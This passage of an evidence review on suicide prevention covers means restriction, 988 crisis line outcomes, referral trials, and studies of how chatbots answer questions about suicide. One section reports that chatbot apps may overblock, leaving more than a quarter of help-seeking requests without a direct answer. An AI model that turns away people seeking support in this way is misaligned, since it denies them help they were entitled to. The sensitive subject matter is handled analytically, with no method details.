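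**Medicines.** After the United Kingdom limited pack sizes for a common painkiller in 1998, hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies. Early evidence on deaths was mixed, but later studies found reductions.

**Firearms.** Five of the six reviews that covered firearms had the lowest quality rating. The newest evidence comes from *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means* (Shank, Smolenski and colleagues, 2025), which included only studies with a concurrent comparison group. Most of its 36 studies concerned firearm laws, and stricter laws were associated with little or no reduction in suicides.

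The weak results for firearm laws are puzzling because Lim and colleagues cite research in which gun ownership is associated with 4.8 times the odds of suicide. Gun owners may differ from other people in other ways, or laws may change ownership only slightly. Lim and colleagues also cite an estimate that a 10% fall in ownership is associated with a 2.5% fall in all suicides. If that is right, a law that reduced ownership by 2% would lower the suicide rate by about half a percent, which few state-level studies could detect. Steeg and colleagues add that data on ownership are poor and that many households have several guns. A small measured effect of laws therefore does not show that access to a gun makes little difference to a person in crisis.

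Apart from the pesticide research, almost all of these studies come from high-income countries, where only a minority of suicides occur. Lim and colleagues found no studies from Africa or South America.

### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans in numbers

Sri Lanka banned three pesticides in stages between 2008 and 2011. From 2011 to 2015, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people, and suicides by all methods fell from 18.3 to 14.3. By subtraction, the rate for all other methods rose from 9.8 to 10.1. This rise of 0.3 is about 7% of the 4.3 fall in pesticide suicides, so switching to other methods appears to have offset little of the reduction. In a country of roughly 21 million people, the overall fall amounts to about 840 fewer deaths a year.

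The new bans may not explain the whole decline. Sri Lanka's suicide rate had been falling since the mid-1990s, after earlier bans, and was 23.5 in 2005 according to one study. By 2011 it was 18.3, an average drop of nearly 0.9 a year. Four more years at that pace would have lowered it by about 3.5, most of the 4.0 drop that followed. This comparison is rough because the two research teams may have calculated rates differently and the new bans had begun before 2011.

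The difference between suicide methods is better evidence. Suicides by other methods did not fall, although they should have if life in Sri Lanka had simply become easier. The researchers also judged that trends in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and civil war were unlikely to explain the decline. I think the bans probably caused a large part of the fall in pesticide suicides, but the figures of 51% for pesticides and 21% overall are closer to upper estimates than to central ones.

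### How much people switch

The same subtraction works for other countries in the data Lim and colleagues collected. The table gives changes in suicides per 100,000 people, rounded to one decimal place.

| Country and measure | Period | Restricted method | All other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, pesticide bans | 2011 to 2015 | −4.3 | +0.3 | −4.0 |
| South Korea, pesticide ban | 2011 to 2013 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −4.6 |
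| Taiwan, pesticide bans | 1987 to 2010 | −5.2 | +7.7 | +2.5 |
| England and Wales, safer domestic gas | 1962–63 to 1970–71 | −8.7 | +0.7 | −8.0 |
| West Germany, safer domestic gas | 1963 to 1976 | −2.2 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Netherlands, safer domestic gas | 1962 to 1973 | −1.4 | +3.4 | +2.1 |

In South Korea, nearly half of the overall fall in suicides came from other methods, which the ban is unlikely to have caused, so the total overstates the ban's effect. In the Netherlands, the total would understate the effect of the change in gas. Suicides by other methods rose there by about two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell, so people switching methods could not plausibly account for the whole rise. Something else was increasing suicides, and the total might have risen further if the gas had not changed.

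Some people may still have switched methods. Suicides by other methods rose by between 25% and 66% in eight countries after gas became safer. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* presents the British case as one without compensating increases, and the table's figures for England and Wales nearly agree. But Lim and colleagues, using a different study of a different period, report that suicides by other methods rose 28% in England and Wales and 57% in Scotland. The result depends a good deal on which years researchers choose.

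Lim and colleagues tested whether people switched to other methods across 29 interventions. They fitted a line to changes in suicides by the restricted method plotted against changes in suicides by all other methods. A slope of −1 would mean that one exactly offset the other, and they found −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). They concluded that changes in other methods were coincidental. The test is weaker than it looks because the line predicts the restricted method from the others, which varied about two and a half times as widely. Even if everyone had switched, that much unrelated variation would have pulled the slope well towards zero. The result is evidence against the idea that restriction regularly fails, but it cannot rule out partial switching in particular countries.

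Local studies examine whether people go to another place when a site has barriers. One meta-analysis described by Steeg and colleagues found that suicides fell by 86% at sites with barriers and rose by 44% at nearby sites. These percentages apply to different starting numbers, and the net result was a 28% fall in suicides by that method. A second meta-analysis, of seven studies, reported no significant displacement, but its estimate was a 46% rise, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to a 154% rise. The two analyses therefore agree more closely than their conclusions suggest, and the second had too little data to show whether displacement occurred.

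Results also differ between cities. Cox and colleagues describe a Canadian city where a barrier ended deaths at a site that had averaged 9.3 a year, but deaths by the same method rose elsewhere in the city, leaving the total for that method unchanged. In a Swiss city, the total was 44, compared with the 95 expected from earlier trends.

The same worry arises at a national level in Australia. Shin, Spittal and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in, and Risk Factors for, Suicide in Public Places*, studied 42,656 suicides between 2001 and 2017. About a quarter occurred in public places, and that share held steady even though annual suicides by one method that regulations had made less lethal, some of them in public places, fell from 498 to 150. Shin and colleagues suggest that other methods may have offset the decrease. This is possible, but the share would also hold steady if suicides at home fell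 at the same rate. The Australian figures given earlier show that total suicides fell by more than a quarter between 2001 and 2007, so a constant share would mean that suicides in public places also fell in those years.

### Do access to means and social conditions dominate?

How much restricting access to means can reduce suicides depends on which methods people use in a country and whether a government can restrict them. Pesticides accounted for 46% of suicides in Sri Lanka in 2011 but only 15% in South Korea, so even a perfect ban could not have cut South Korea's rate by more than 15% unless it also affected other methods. *Place, the Built Environment, and Means Restriction in Suicide Prevention* (2019) notes that some methods use things found in most homes, and no general law can keep people away from those. Barriers are highly effective where deaths cluster, but about 69% of suicides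 in Australia happened at home. A rich country that has already made its gas safer and uses few dangerous pesticides may have no single restriction left that would reduce suicides as much as Sri Lanka's pesticide bans did.

The same data indirectly support the idea that social conditions matter. Across the 29 interventions, suicides by the restricted method fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000. In the middle half of cases, the change in suicides by other methods ranged from a fall of 2.22 to a rise of 1.65. Factors unrelated to the restriction often changed national rates at least as much as the restriction did.

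Those forces could include unemployment, debt, drinking or family breakdown, but the studies seldom covered them. Ten of the twelve entries on domestic gas in Lim and colleagues' table have no information about economic or social conditions. For England and Wales, researchers noted some increase in unemployment but found it difficult to determine the effect.

**Unemployment.** Taiwan's suicide rate climbed after 1993, during a decade of rising unemployment, and South Korea's rose after the 2008 financial crisis. These are correlations in time, and recessions also change people's debts, drinking and access to services, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of job loss from national rates alone. Comparing individuals doesn't solve the problem, because severe depression can lead to job loss as well as result from it.

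**Economic support.** Inner Mongolia introduced pesticide bans in 2011 and 2012, while social policies were also reducing poverty and funding public services. Its overall suicide rate fell from 7.2 per 100,000 in 2008–2011 to 4.8 in 2012–2015, and the fall in pesticide suicides accounts for 1.7 of that 2.4. The social policies might explain roughly the remaining 0.7. But when Lim and colleagues compared single years instead of four-year averages, they found no clear change in suicides by other methods, so even this figure is doubtful. Studying a benefit that reached some regions earlier than others, for reasons unrelated to their suicide rates, would provide stronger evidence.

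**Alcohol policy.** Conflict with other people was the most common trigger in five of the six Sri Lankan studies that examined triggers. One study found that men's alcohol misuse contributed to self-poisoning both directly and through violence and arguments at home, which also endangered their wives and children. A tax that reduced heavy drinking might prevent some of these crises. But these studies describe people who had already harmed themselves, so they cannot be used to estimate how many suicides a tax would prevent.

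**Access to care.** *Overview evidence on interventions for population suicide* reports that around 90% of people who die by suicide in high-income countries have a diagnosed mental disorder, compared with 40% to 60% in studies from China and India. Psychiatric treatment would therefore miss more of the people at risk in those two countries, which strengthens the case for measures that need no diagnosis. Better emergency treatment in hospitals makes suicide attempts less often fatal, so it may explain some of the declines in suicide deaths that researchers attribute to restricting access to means.

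These studies therefore support the upstream premise well for lethal means that are common and that a government can restrict. They leave it plausible but unproven for income, work and alcohol. *Preventing suicide* may well be right that social determinants are important, but the strong results from pesticide bans cannot replace trials of income support.

### Media coverage and information about methods

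A chatbot company cannot ban a pesticide, but it can control what information its chatbot gives. *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods* (2010) distinguishes physical access from "cognitive availability" (roughly, how readily suicide comes to mind as an option). The main research on cognitive availability concerns the media.

In the best-known case, newspapers sensationalized suicides on Vienna's transport system in the mid-1980s, and the number rose to nine deaths and ten attempts in the first half of 1987. Experts then gave journalists guidelines on how to report suicide. The figures dropped to two deaths and one attempt, and Cox and colleagues report that the numbers stayed near that level through the end of the study in 1996. A later analysis that allowed for earlier trends found some evidence of 81 fewer suicides nationwide.

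The guidelines came when suicides were at their peak, so some decline was likely without them. But a decline lasting more than nine years is harder to explain that way, so I consider Vienna fairly good evidence that sensational coverage can cause deaths.

The Vienna example applies only loosely to chatbots. A newspaper describes a method to thousands of people who were not looking for it, while a chatbot usually answers someone who has asked. The guidelines removed that unsought exposure, but a chatbot's refusal has to stop someone who is already searching and can look elsewhere. A closer parallel would be a chatbot that brought up a method the user had not mentioned.

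### Withholding method information

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside says in an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances that chatbots should never advise on suicide methods (Frances, 2025, *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*). She argues that reducing access to a person's preferred method is among the most effective forms of prevention, so a chatbot should block the path to it every time. This is expert opinion, and the evidence behind it comes from physical restrictions.

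How often chatbots block that path is easier to measure. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama in March 2026. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times in its consumer app and 100 times through the connection that software developers use. An AI model then judged whether each of the 30,000 replies answered the question.

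The chatbots answered questions about lethality directly 23.9% of the time in the apps and 47.7% of the time through the direct connection. For the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the figures were 4.6% and 24.8%. Gemini was an exception, answering directly slightly more often in its app. Much of the protection evidently comes from the companies' own apps, so a game or homework tool that someone else builds on the same model does not automatically have it.

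The apps still answered 99.4% of questions about statistics and policy, so withholding dangerous details need not mean refusing to discuss suicide. But the apps may be overblocking, since more than a quarter of their replies to requests for help or guidance did not answer directly. Some of those replies gave a crisis line, but a person who asks for advice and gets a refusal may reasonably feel turned away. The findings are limited because the study used single questions in English, a direct answer is not always harmful, and newer models have replaced several of those tested.

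None of this shows how many deaths a refusal prevents. The unknown in the earlier formula is *q*, here the share of people who find the information elsewhere before the crisis passes. It could be high, because another chatbot or a search engine is much easier to reach than another site is for a person who meets a barrier. Partial coverage also weakens the measure, much as licensing buyers does less than a ban. Still, withholding the most dangerous details inconveniences ordinary users very little, so companies have good reason to do it even if the benefit is small, though less reason to count it as equivalent to a national restriction.

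### Advising distance from lethal means

The other candidate is closer to real means restriction. Clinicians already practise it as lethal means counselling, asking patients which lethal means they have access to and agreeing a plan to store them more securely or away from home. *The Impact of Lethal Means Counseling on Openness to Out‐of‐Home Firearm Storage* (2026) explains that secure storage gives a person a chance to pause and lets a spouse or another adult in the household temporarily limit access. Ideally, the conversation happens before a crisis.

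The outcome named in that paper's title is openness to storing firearms elsewhere, which is only an indirect measure of suicide deaths. *Development of an intervention to incentivize secure firearm storage among veterans* (2026) states that the effect of stand-alone counselling on suicide rates is unknown. The evidence is better when counselling is part of a safety plan with follow-up, but then nobody can tell how much of the benefit comes from the counselling.

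In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots give this kind of advice. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help. They recorded whether replies after the first refusal advised the user to put distance between themselves and anything dangerous, for example by locking it away or giving it to someone else. A human rater agreed with the automated coding of this item on 94% of the replies checked.

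The share of replies with advice about access to means ranged from 0.0% to 97.3% across models. OpenAI's five models gave it in 65% to 97% of replies, Anthropic's four in 2% to 29% and Google's three in 4% to 6%. xAI's Grok never gave it. The rate fell from one version to the next in both OpenAI pairs and rose in both Anthropic pairs. Companies that offer similar referrals evidently have no common view on whether a chatbot should raise access to means at all.

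The percentages leave out the first reply, where a chatbot might already have given the advice. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models without the extra instructions that consumer apps may add. A third of the conversations began with only a passive wish to be dead, which makes the right reply less obvious. Listing things to lock away could bring to mind a method the person had not considered, so general wording is probably safer unless the user has mentioned something specific.

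Whether users follow the advice matters more than how often they receive it. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gives the advice to 80% of the people who need it, a tenth of those who receive it act on it, and acting halves their risk. Deaths in the whole group would then fall by 4%. Giving the advice to everyone would raise that to 5%, while doubling the share who act would raise it to 8%. The studies of chatbots count only what the chatbot wrote. In a trial, researchers could ask users a few days later whether they had moved anything, which would be far easier than counting deaths.

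Relatives and friends may be a better audience. They are not in crisis themselves, they can act before the person at risk is willing to, and some already ask chatbots what to do. One of Cantor and colleagues' questions came from a user worried about a suicidal friend. All five chatbots answered it every time, but the published results do not show whether any mentioned lethal means. Advice on limiting access to lethal means could also go into the notices that OpenAI and Meta send to parents, who can usually lock a cupboard the same evening.

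## Studies of crisis lines

Most people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts get the number of a crisis line, and that referral is worth little unless the line helps the people who use it. Studies of calls find that callers generally feel better by the end. Whether crisis lines lower the number of suicides is much less certain, and two 2026 studies of the American line reached different conclusions.

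### What happens in a call

Callers to the 988 Lifeline first pick a service from a menu. The system sends the call to a local centre, generally based on the caller's approximate location, and moves it to a national backup centre if nobody answers within about two minutes. Texts and chats can wait five minutes before they are moved. These rules appear in *Capacity and Federal Assessment of the 988 Lifeline* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Local counsellors can direct callers to nearby clinics and mobile crisis teams, while backup counsellors know less about the services in the caller's area.

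The counsellor then works out how much danger the caller is in, tries to calm the crisis and agrees with the caller on what to do next. That may mean a referral for treatment or, at some centres, a safety plan. For *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, Shields, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed 97 staff and interviewed 28 of them. Staff strongly supported safety plans but adapted them to the caller, and one counsellor described spending a whole call on one part of the plan. Some callers became nervous when a counsellor raised lethal means or emergency procedures, because they associated "emergency" with hospital. Counsellors also felt they could do little for people whose main problems were housing, work or insurance, which belong to the upstream layers.

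Crisis line conversations are short. In Nevada, their monthly average length in 2025 ranged from 14.5 to 21.6 minutes, according to *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Toro Ruilowa, Chea and colleagues, 2026). Some centres call the person again afterwards.

Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* cites a 2024 white paper that found involuntary rescues to be rare, but gives no rate. 988 now receives close to 700,000 contacts a month, so even a rate of 1% would mean about 7,000 rescues a month. GAO's list of the statistics that the government publishes about 988 includes answer rates and the length of conversations, but not rescues. A published rate would also be useful to chatbot companies, since many respondents in a recent survey worried about forced hospitalization, and a chatbot could respond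 to that worry by citing the rate.

### How callers feel before and after

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies of easily accessible help for adults with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Nine covered telephone crisis lines and seven covered text-based services. The results were consistent across countries. In Belgium, 487 callers who answered an automated survey before and after their call reported less suicidality afterwards. In Lebanon, there were large drops in distress among 4,657 callers. Distress also fell during text exchanges with a Canadian helpline.

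The one exception was a moderated Dutch online forum where people with suicidal thoughts talked to each other. Of the 106 users who completed a survey, 35% felt better, 12% felt worse and 53% noticed no change. Talking about suicidal thoughts evidently doesn't help in every setting, but the forum differed from the crisis lines in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to trained counsellors.

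The before-and-after studies don't compare callers with similar people who did not call. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would have felt better later anyway. This explains a change over several weeks better than a change within a 20-minute call. But even a short call is subject to other biases. Someone who hangs up in frustration probably won't answer the closing questions, and someone who fears the police may say they feel better to end the conversation.

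Madelyn Gould, who has led much of the American research on crisis lines, and her colleagues also interviewed people after their calls. In one of their studies, 44% of suicidal and crisis callers who received a referral went on to use mental health care. The others cited cost, practical obstacles and their own attitudes to treatment. When a chatbot refers someone to a crisis line, making the call is another step at which they can drop out. If ten of every hundred people given the number called it, and the counsellor referred all ten for treatment, about four would receive it. Trials have tested ways to raise these shares.

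In another study, Gould and colleagues asked 550 people about follow-up calls they had received from a crisis centre, and 79% said the calls had stopped them from ending their lives. This is strong evidence that people valued the calls, but the share whose deaths were prevented must be far lower than 79%, because most people at high risk survive. The calls may have prevented attempts, which are much more common than deaths.

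### Listening in on calls

Researchers can have independent coders rate calls instead of relying on callers' own ratings. Britton and colleagues did this for the first and last parts of 647 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line, in a study that Spahn and colleagues include. The coders rated distress, suicidal ideation and the urgency of suicidal thoughts lower in the last part than in the first.

Comparing counsellors is more informative, because callers in both groups are equally likely to calm down on their own. Gould and colleagues monitored 1,507 calls while the national line was introducing Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training, a standard course for helpers. By the end of the call, callers seemed less depressed, suicidal and overwhelmed, and more hopeful, if their counsellor had taken the course. Unless the trained counsellors were already better before the course, what a counsellor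 does on the phone affects how callers feel.

Mishara and colleagues listened silently to a sample of 1,206 calls in Canada and found no significant difference in outcomes between volunteers and paid staff. In the Canadian text service, longer exchanges were associated with fuller exploration of the problem and better plans for action, but people who were already recovering may have written more.

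The 988 network has more than 200 independent centres, so the same referral can lead to quite different help. Shields and colleagues note that little is known about the centres' quality of care, and they call for research on how practice varies within and between them. Companies that send people to 988 therefore cannot assume that callers will get help as good as that found in the best studies.

### Deaths after the launch of 988

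Neither kind of study can show whether fewer people die. In a research letter published in *JAMA* in April 2026, Patel, Liu and Jena used national death records to look for an effect of the switch to 988. This number replaced the old ten-digit crisis line in July 2022, with more than $1.5 billion in extra funding for staff and centres. They fitted a statistical model to deaths from January 1999 until the launch, allowing for seasonal patterns, and projected it to December 2024.

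AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 after the 988 Lifeline launched, 4,372 fewer than the 39,901 a model predicted. Some news reports misstated the age range, including PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026), which gave it as 15 to 23.

| Group | Rise in answered calls | Suicides compared with the projection | 95% confidence interval |
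|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | Not given | −11.0% | −13.1% to −8.7% |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states with the largest rise in calls | 146.2% | −18.2% | −21.1% to −15.2% |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states with the smallest rise in calls | 23.6% | −10.6% | −13.2% to −7.9% |
| Ages 65 and over, whole country | Not given | −4.5% | −7.1% to −1.8% |

The comparisons test whether something other than 988 explains the fall. If 988 caused it, the fall should be largest where use of the line grew most, and the first two groups of states fit that prediction. The fall should also be smaller among older people, who use the line less, and it was. England had no similar change to its crisis lines and no comparable fall among young people, which makes an international trend less likely. Cancer deaths did not change significantly, so the method did not produce a fall for every cause of death.

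The result does not depend entirely on a pessimistic projection. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) reports that the suicide rate in this age group fell from nearly 18 per 100,000 in 2022 to about 15. The finding also held when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the baseline.

### Why 988 may not explain the whole fall

Patel told the Harvard Gazette that the possible effect looked slight when the team first examined all ages together. The large fall appeared when they divided the population by age. Young people use the line most, so it was sensible to examine them separately, but choosing a group after seeing the overall result makes a chance finding more likely. The headline figure also does not apply to the whole population.

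Falls in suicide did not grow steadily with the rise in calls. The ten states where calls rose most, which include New York and Virginia, have about a sixth of the US population. If suicides fell by 18.2% there and by 10.6% in the ten states where calls rose least, the other 30 states must have averaged a fall of only about 9%, smaller than in either group, for the national figure to be 11.0%. This calculation is approximate because separate projections for groups of states need not add up exactly to the national one.

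The 4.5% fall among older people could be a small effect of 988, or something else may have been lowering suicides, or the projections may have been slightly too high. If either of the last two explanations applied equally to younger people, about 6.5 percentage points of their fall would remain, or roughly 2,600 deaths.

Other crisis services have grown alongside the 988 number. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) cites a survey of state agencies in which the work of mobile crisis teams had grown by 40% since 2022 and the work of crisis stabilization centres had more than doubled. No formal reply to the letter seems to have appeared, but Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who studies mental health policy at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that states with more calls may also be investing more in other kinds of prevention. Patel and his co-authors accept that their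 design cannot prove causation.

How effective each call would have to be depends partly on how many more people contacted the line after the launch. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025), in *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, counted 16.3 million contacts over the same 30 months, or 14.5 million without those that went on to the Veterans Crisis Line. At the pace of June 2022 there would have been about 8.3 million, so the launch brought roughly 6.2 million more. Purtle and colleagues assume two contacts per person, which makes that about 3.1 million people.

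If half of these callers were aged 15 to 34 and had the same risk as other Americans with serious suicidal thoughts, about 4,500 would die by suicide within a year. The calls would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to account for the full 4,372. If the callers' risk was five times as high, preventing one death in five would be enough, which is easier to believe. Better service for people who would have called anyway, or publicity that encouraged people to seek other help, could also have contributed. Still, 4,372 looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate.

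### A second study finds no fall

*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) compares changes in outcomes between states where local centres had left a much larger share of calls unanswered before July 2022 and other states. The states with more unanswered calls had the most to gain from the new funding. Local centres in those states went on to answer more calls, but suicide deaths did not fall detectably more there than elsewhere. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions.

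This design accounts for the general decline in suicide better than a projection does, because a decline that affects all states equally cancels out. For the same reason, it would not detect any benefit that 988 brought equally to every state, for example from having a number that is easier to remember. Calls that a local centre misses normally go to a backup centre, so part of the improvement was that local centres answered calls that backup centres would otherwise have taken. The study is therefore good evidence that extra local capacity did not quickly reduce deaths, but much weaker evidence about what would happen without a crisis line.

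The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since Patel's team also saw little effect across all ages, and a modest benefit among young people is compatible with both. Neither study follows individual callers. Linking call records to death records would be a more direct test, but it would require great care with privacy. *Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation* describes a planned study of whether suicide deaths, attempts and emergency visits change in states that charge a phone fee to pay for 988.

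### Use, answer rates and funding

By March 2026, 988 had received 23.3 million contacts since its launch, including 15.8 million calls, and volume was 15% higher than a year earlier. Purtle and colleagues estimated that 1.6% of Americans, about 5.4 million people, used it in 2024. According to GAO's July report, 16.9 million adults and adolescents had serious thoughts of suicide that year. Many 988 users were not suicidal, but even if all of them had been, the line would have reached only about a third of those 16.9 million people.

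Calls generally get through. The share that counsellors answered rose from about 83% in July 2022 to 90% in September 2025, and the average wait stayed under 40 seconds. State figures varied widely, from 57% to 100%. Text and chat were less dependable:

- Monthly answer rates for texts ranged from 82% to 100%, and for chats from 70% to 99%.
- The average wait for a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes.
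- In September 2025, local centres in some states answered only about 6% of the texts and chats they received, although backup centres could take the rest.

Officials told GAO that surges in volume in June and July 2024 had lowered answer rates and lengthened waits for texts and chats. Text conversations also take counsellors longer than calls, though some counsellors handle several at once.

Staffing is the main constraint. In a 2025 survey described by KFF, about three in four centres reported staff shortages, and 89% had some difficulty finding the resources to hire. Only 12 states have passed phone fees to pay for the line, and the others rely on money that may vary from year to year. OPEN MINDS's *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health* reports that in May 2026 the federal government awarded $255 million over five years to Vibrant, the nonprofit that runs the network.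 Federal staff cuts seem to have done little damage so far. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) found that contacts rose 23% in the 2025 fiscal year and that groups representing users described the service as consistent.

### The LGBTQ+ youth service

The 988 service for LGBTQ+ young people did close. From September 2022 they could press 3 to reach counsellors trained to help them. Monthly contacts rose from 1,752 at the start to 69,571 in June 2025, about 8% of 988's total. The service was already struggling to keep up before it closed, and it never answered more than about 85% of calls in any month.

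The government ended the 988 Lifeline's special service for LGBTQ+ young people on 17 July 2025. Officials told NPR that the service had used up the more than $33 million Congress had set aside for it, out of nearly $520 million for 988 that year (*Trump administration ends 988 Lifeline's special service for LGBTQ+ young people*, 2025). The administration also said it would no longer "silo" these callers. They could still call the general line, but could no longer choose a specially trained counsellor.

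The option returned at the end of September 2026 after pressure from lawmakers of both parties, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (2026). The Trevor Project, a charity that once handled about half of the service's contacts, is not taking part, and MindSite News' *The Crisis Line for LGBTQ+ Youth Is Coming Back* reports that the administrators rejected its proposal to do so.

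These changes matter for referral because much of a chatbot's information comes from older text. During the 14-month gap, a model trained before the closure could have directed a teenager to press 3, an option that no longer existed. A banner that draws on a helpline directory avoids this problem if somebody keeps the directory up to date.

### Room for more referrals from chatbots

Chatbots could connect the 988 Lifeline with people it does not reach now. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more said they would look for mental health support from generative AI than from the Lifeline.

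The extra work this would create depends on uptake, the share of people offered the number who use it. If a fifth of the roughly 1.35 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate were in the United States and one in ten of those contacted 988, the line would receive about 117,000 more contacts a month, an increase of about 17%. That is slightly more than last year's growth. If half of them contacted 988, volume would rise by more than 80%. Both figures are rough, because some users return week after week and some would have called anyway.

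The way people make contact matters as much as the total number of contacts. Someone who has been typing to a chatbot may well prefer to keep typing. The line received about 213,000 texts and chats in September 2025. If 117,000 more arrived that way, volume would rise by 55% in the channels that already handle surges worst. A company that raised uptake without warning the crisis lines could leave people waiting just when they had agreed to seek help.

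Funding would have to grow as well. Federal funding for 988 was roughly $60 per contact in 2025. At that rate, 117,000 extra contacts a month would cost nearly $90 million a year, before any state spending. Google's $30 million for crisis lines is spread across the world over three years. An additional contact may cost less than the average one, but not if centres have to recruit and train new counsellors to answer it.

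Official statistics do not show how many people contact crisis lines because a chatbot referred them. GAO used monthly totals for each service and type of contact, which do not record what prompted a person to get in touch. The officials it interviewed attributed the growth in contacts to factors such as advertising, natural disasters and high-profile suicides. California's reports on referrals will not provide the missing information.

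Crisis lines could ask people where they heard about the service, but extra questions can discourage people from continuing. Federal officials attribute part of the growth in contacts to a shorter pre-chat survey, and many people left a Canadian prevention platform when asked for personal information. To avoid adding a question, a chatbot's link to a crisis chat could carry a tag with the chatbot's name and nothing about the user. The line could then count the contacts from each chatbot and see how many of those people gave up before a counsellor answered.

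## Trials of referral prompts, follow-up and clinic alerts

The 988 Lifeline's statistics do not show whether a chatbot's referral made any difference, but a randomised trial could. Researchers assign people to different kinds of help by chance, so later differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect who chose which kind. Most of the relevant trials predate ChatGPT or do not involve chatbots, but they are still the best evidence on whether people act on an automatic referral and what must follow it to reduce suicidal behaviour.

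### Why trials rarely count deaths

The rarer an outcome is, the more people a trial needs. Suppose a share *p₁* of the comparison group has the outcome and a share *p₂* of the treated group does. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

people. The table applies this to treatments that change an outcome by a fifth. The last two starting rates are close to those in studies described below.

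| Outcome | Comparison group | Treated group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide within a year, general population | 0.014% | 0.0112% | 2.5 million |
| Suicide within a year, group at very high risk | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Suicide attempt within a year, veterans who contacted a crisis line | 7.8% | 6.2% | 4,200 |
| Use of a crisis service after a referral | 40% | 48% | 600 |

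Smaller effects take much larger trials to detect. A trial would need more than four times as many people to detect a 10% cut in deaths as to detect a 20% cut.

Researchers therefore measure uptake, suicidal ideation or attempts, or they combine attempts and deaths into one figure that consists mostly of attempts. Each of these is an imperfect substitute for measuring deaths alone. For example, more calls to a crisis line need not mean fewer deaths.

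### Asking people why they would not call

In 2017, Koko ran an anonymous network where users wrote about stressful situations and helped one another see them differently. It now supplies the safety plan tool linked from Claude's crisis banner. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock used the network to test a short automated exchange in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*. Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of its service. Software, with human moderators for uncertain cases, then flagged posts by 1,580 of them as signs of a possible crisis.

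All 1,580 participants saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The 805 people in the control group then carried on as usual. Koko's bot asked the other 775 how likely they were to use the services. Anyone who answered "very likely" also carried on, and the rest saw a menu of possible reasons for not contacting a service. Tapping a reason brought up a few sentences that acknowledged the worry and corrected any misunderstanding. For example, people who feared a visit from the police learned that active rescue happened in fewer than 1% of cases.

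Only 21.8% of those asked said they were very likely to use the services. Among the others, 53% just wanted to chat, 43% did not want anyone to call the police, and 31% felt their thoughts were too intense to share.

A follow-up question asked people whether they had tried any of the services. Only 41% replied, a median of 11 hours later. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the group that received the exchange said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group, a relative increase of 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). If none of the people who didn't reply had used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person using a crisis service for every 23 who received the exchange.

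The trial did not exclude people at high risk. Nearly half of those who replied had a past attempt, a current plan or significant suicidal thoughts. The effect did not differ detectably between them and the rest, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

The main weakness is that nobody verified what people told the bot about using a service. Those who had just discussed their reluctance with it may have felt more pressure to say they had used one. One of the researchers, Robert Morris, also co-founded Koko. It is unclear which part of the exchange helped. People who explored more reasons were no more likely to report using a service, so the opening question may have mattered as much as the information.

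The control group got roughly what a chatbot user gets from a crisis banner, and between 16% and 40% of them reported using a service. The earlier estimate of extra contacts for 988 assumed a lower rate, one in ten, but people who join a mental health network may be more willing to seek help than ChatGPT's users.

### A Dutch trial that found no effect

The Dutch crisis line, 113 Suicide Prevention, tried something similar on its website, where about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. Roughly 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the line. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 1,222 people who scored as severe and did not already intend to make contact.

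Everyone first picked a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a message addressing that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the other half read general advice. The final screen had two buttons, one to leave and one to reach the helpline.

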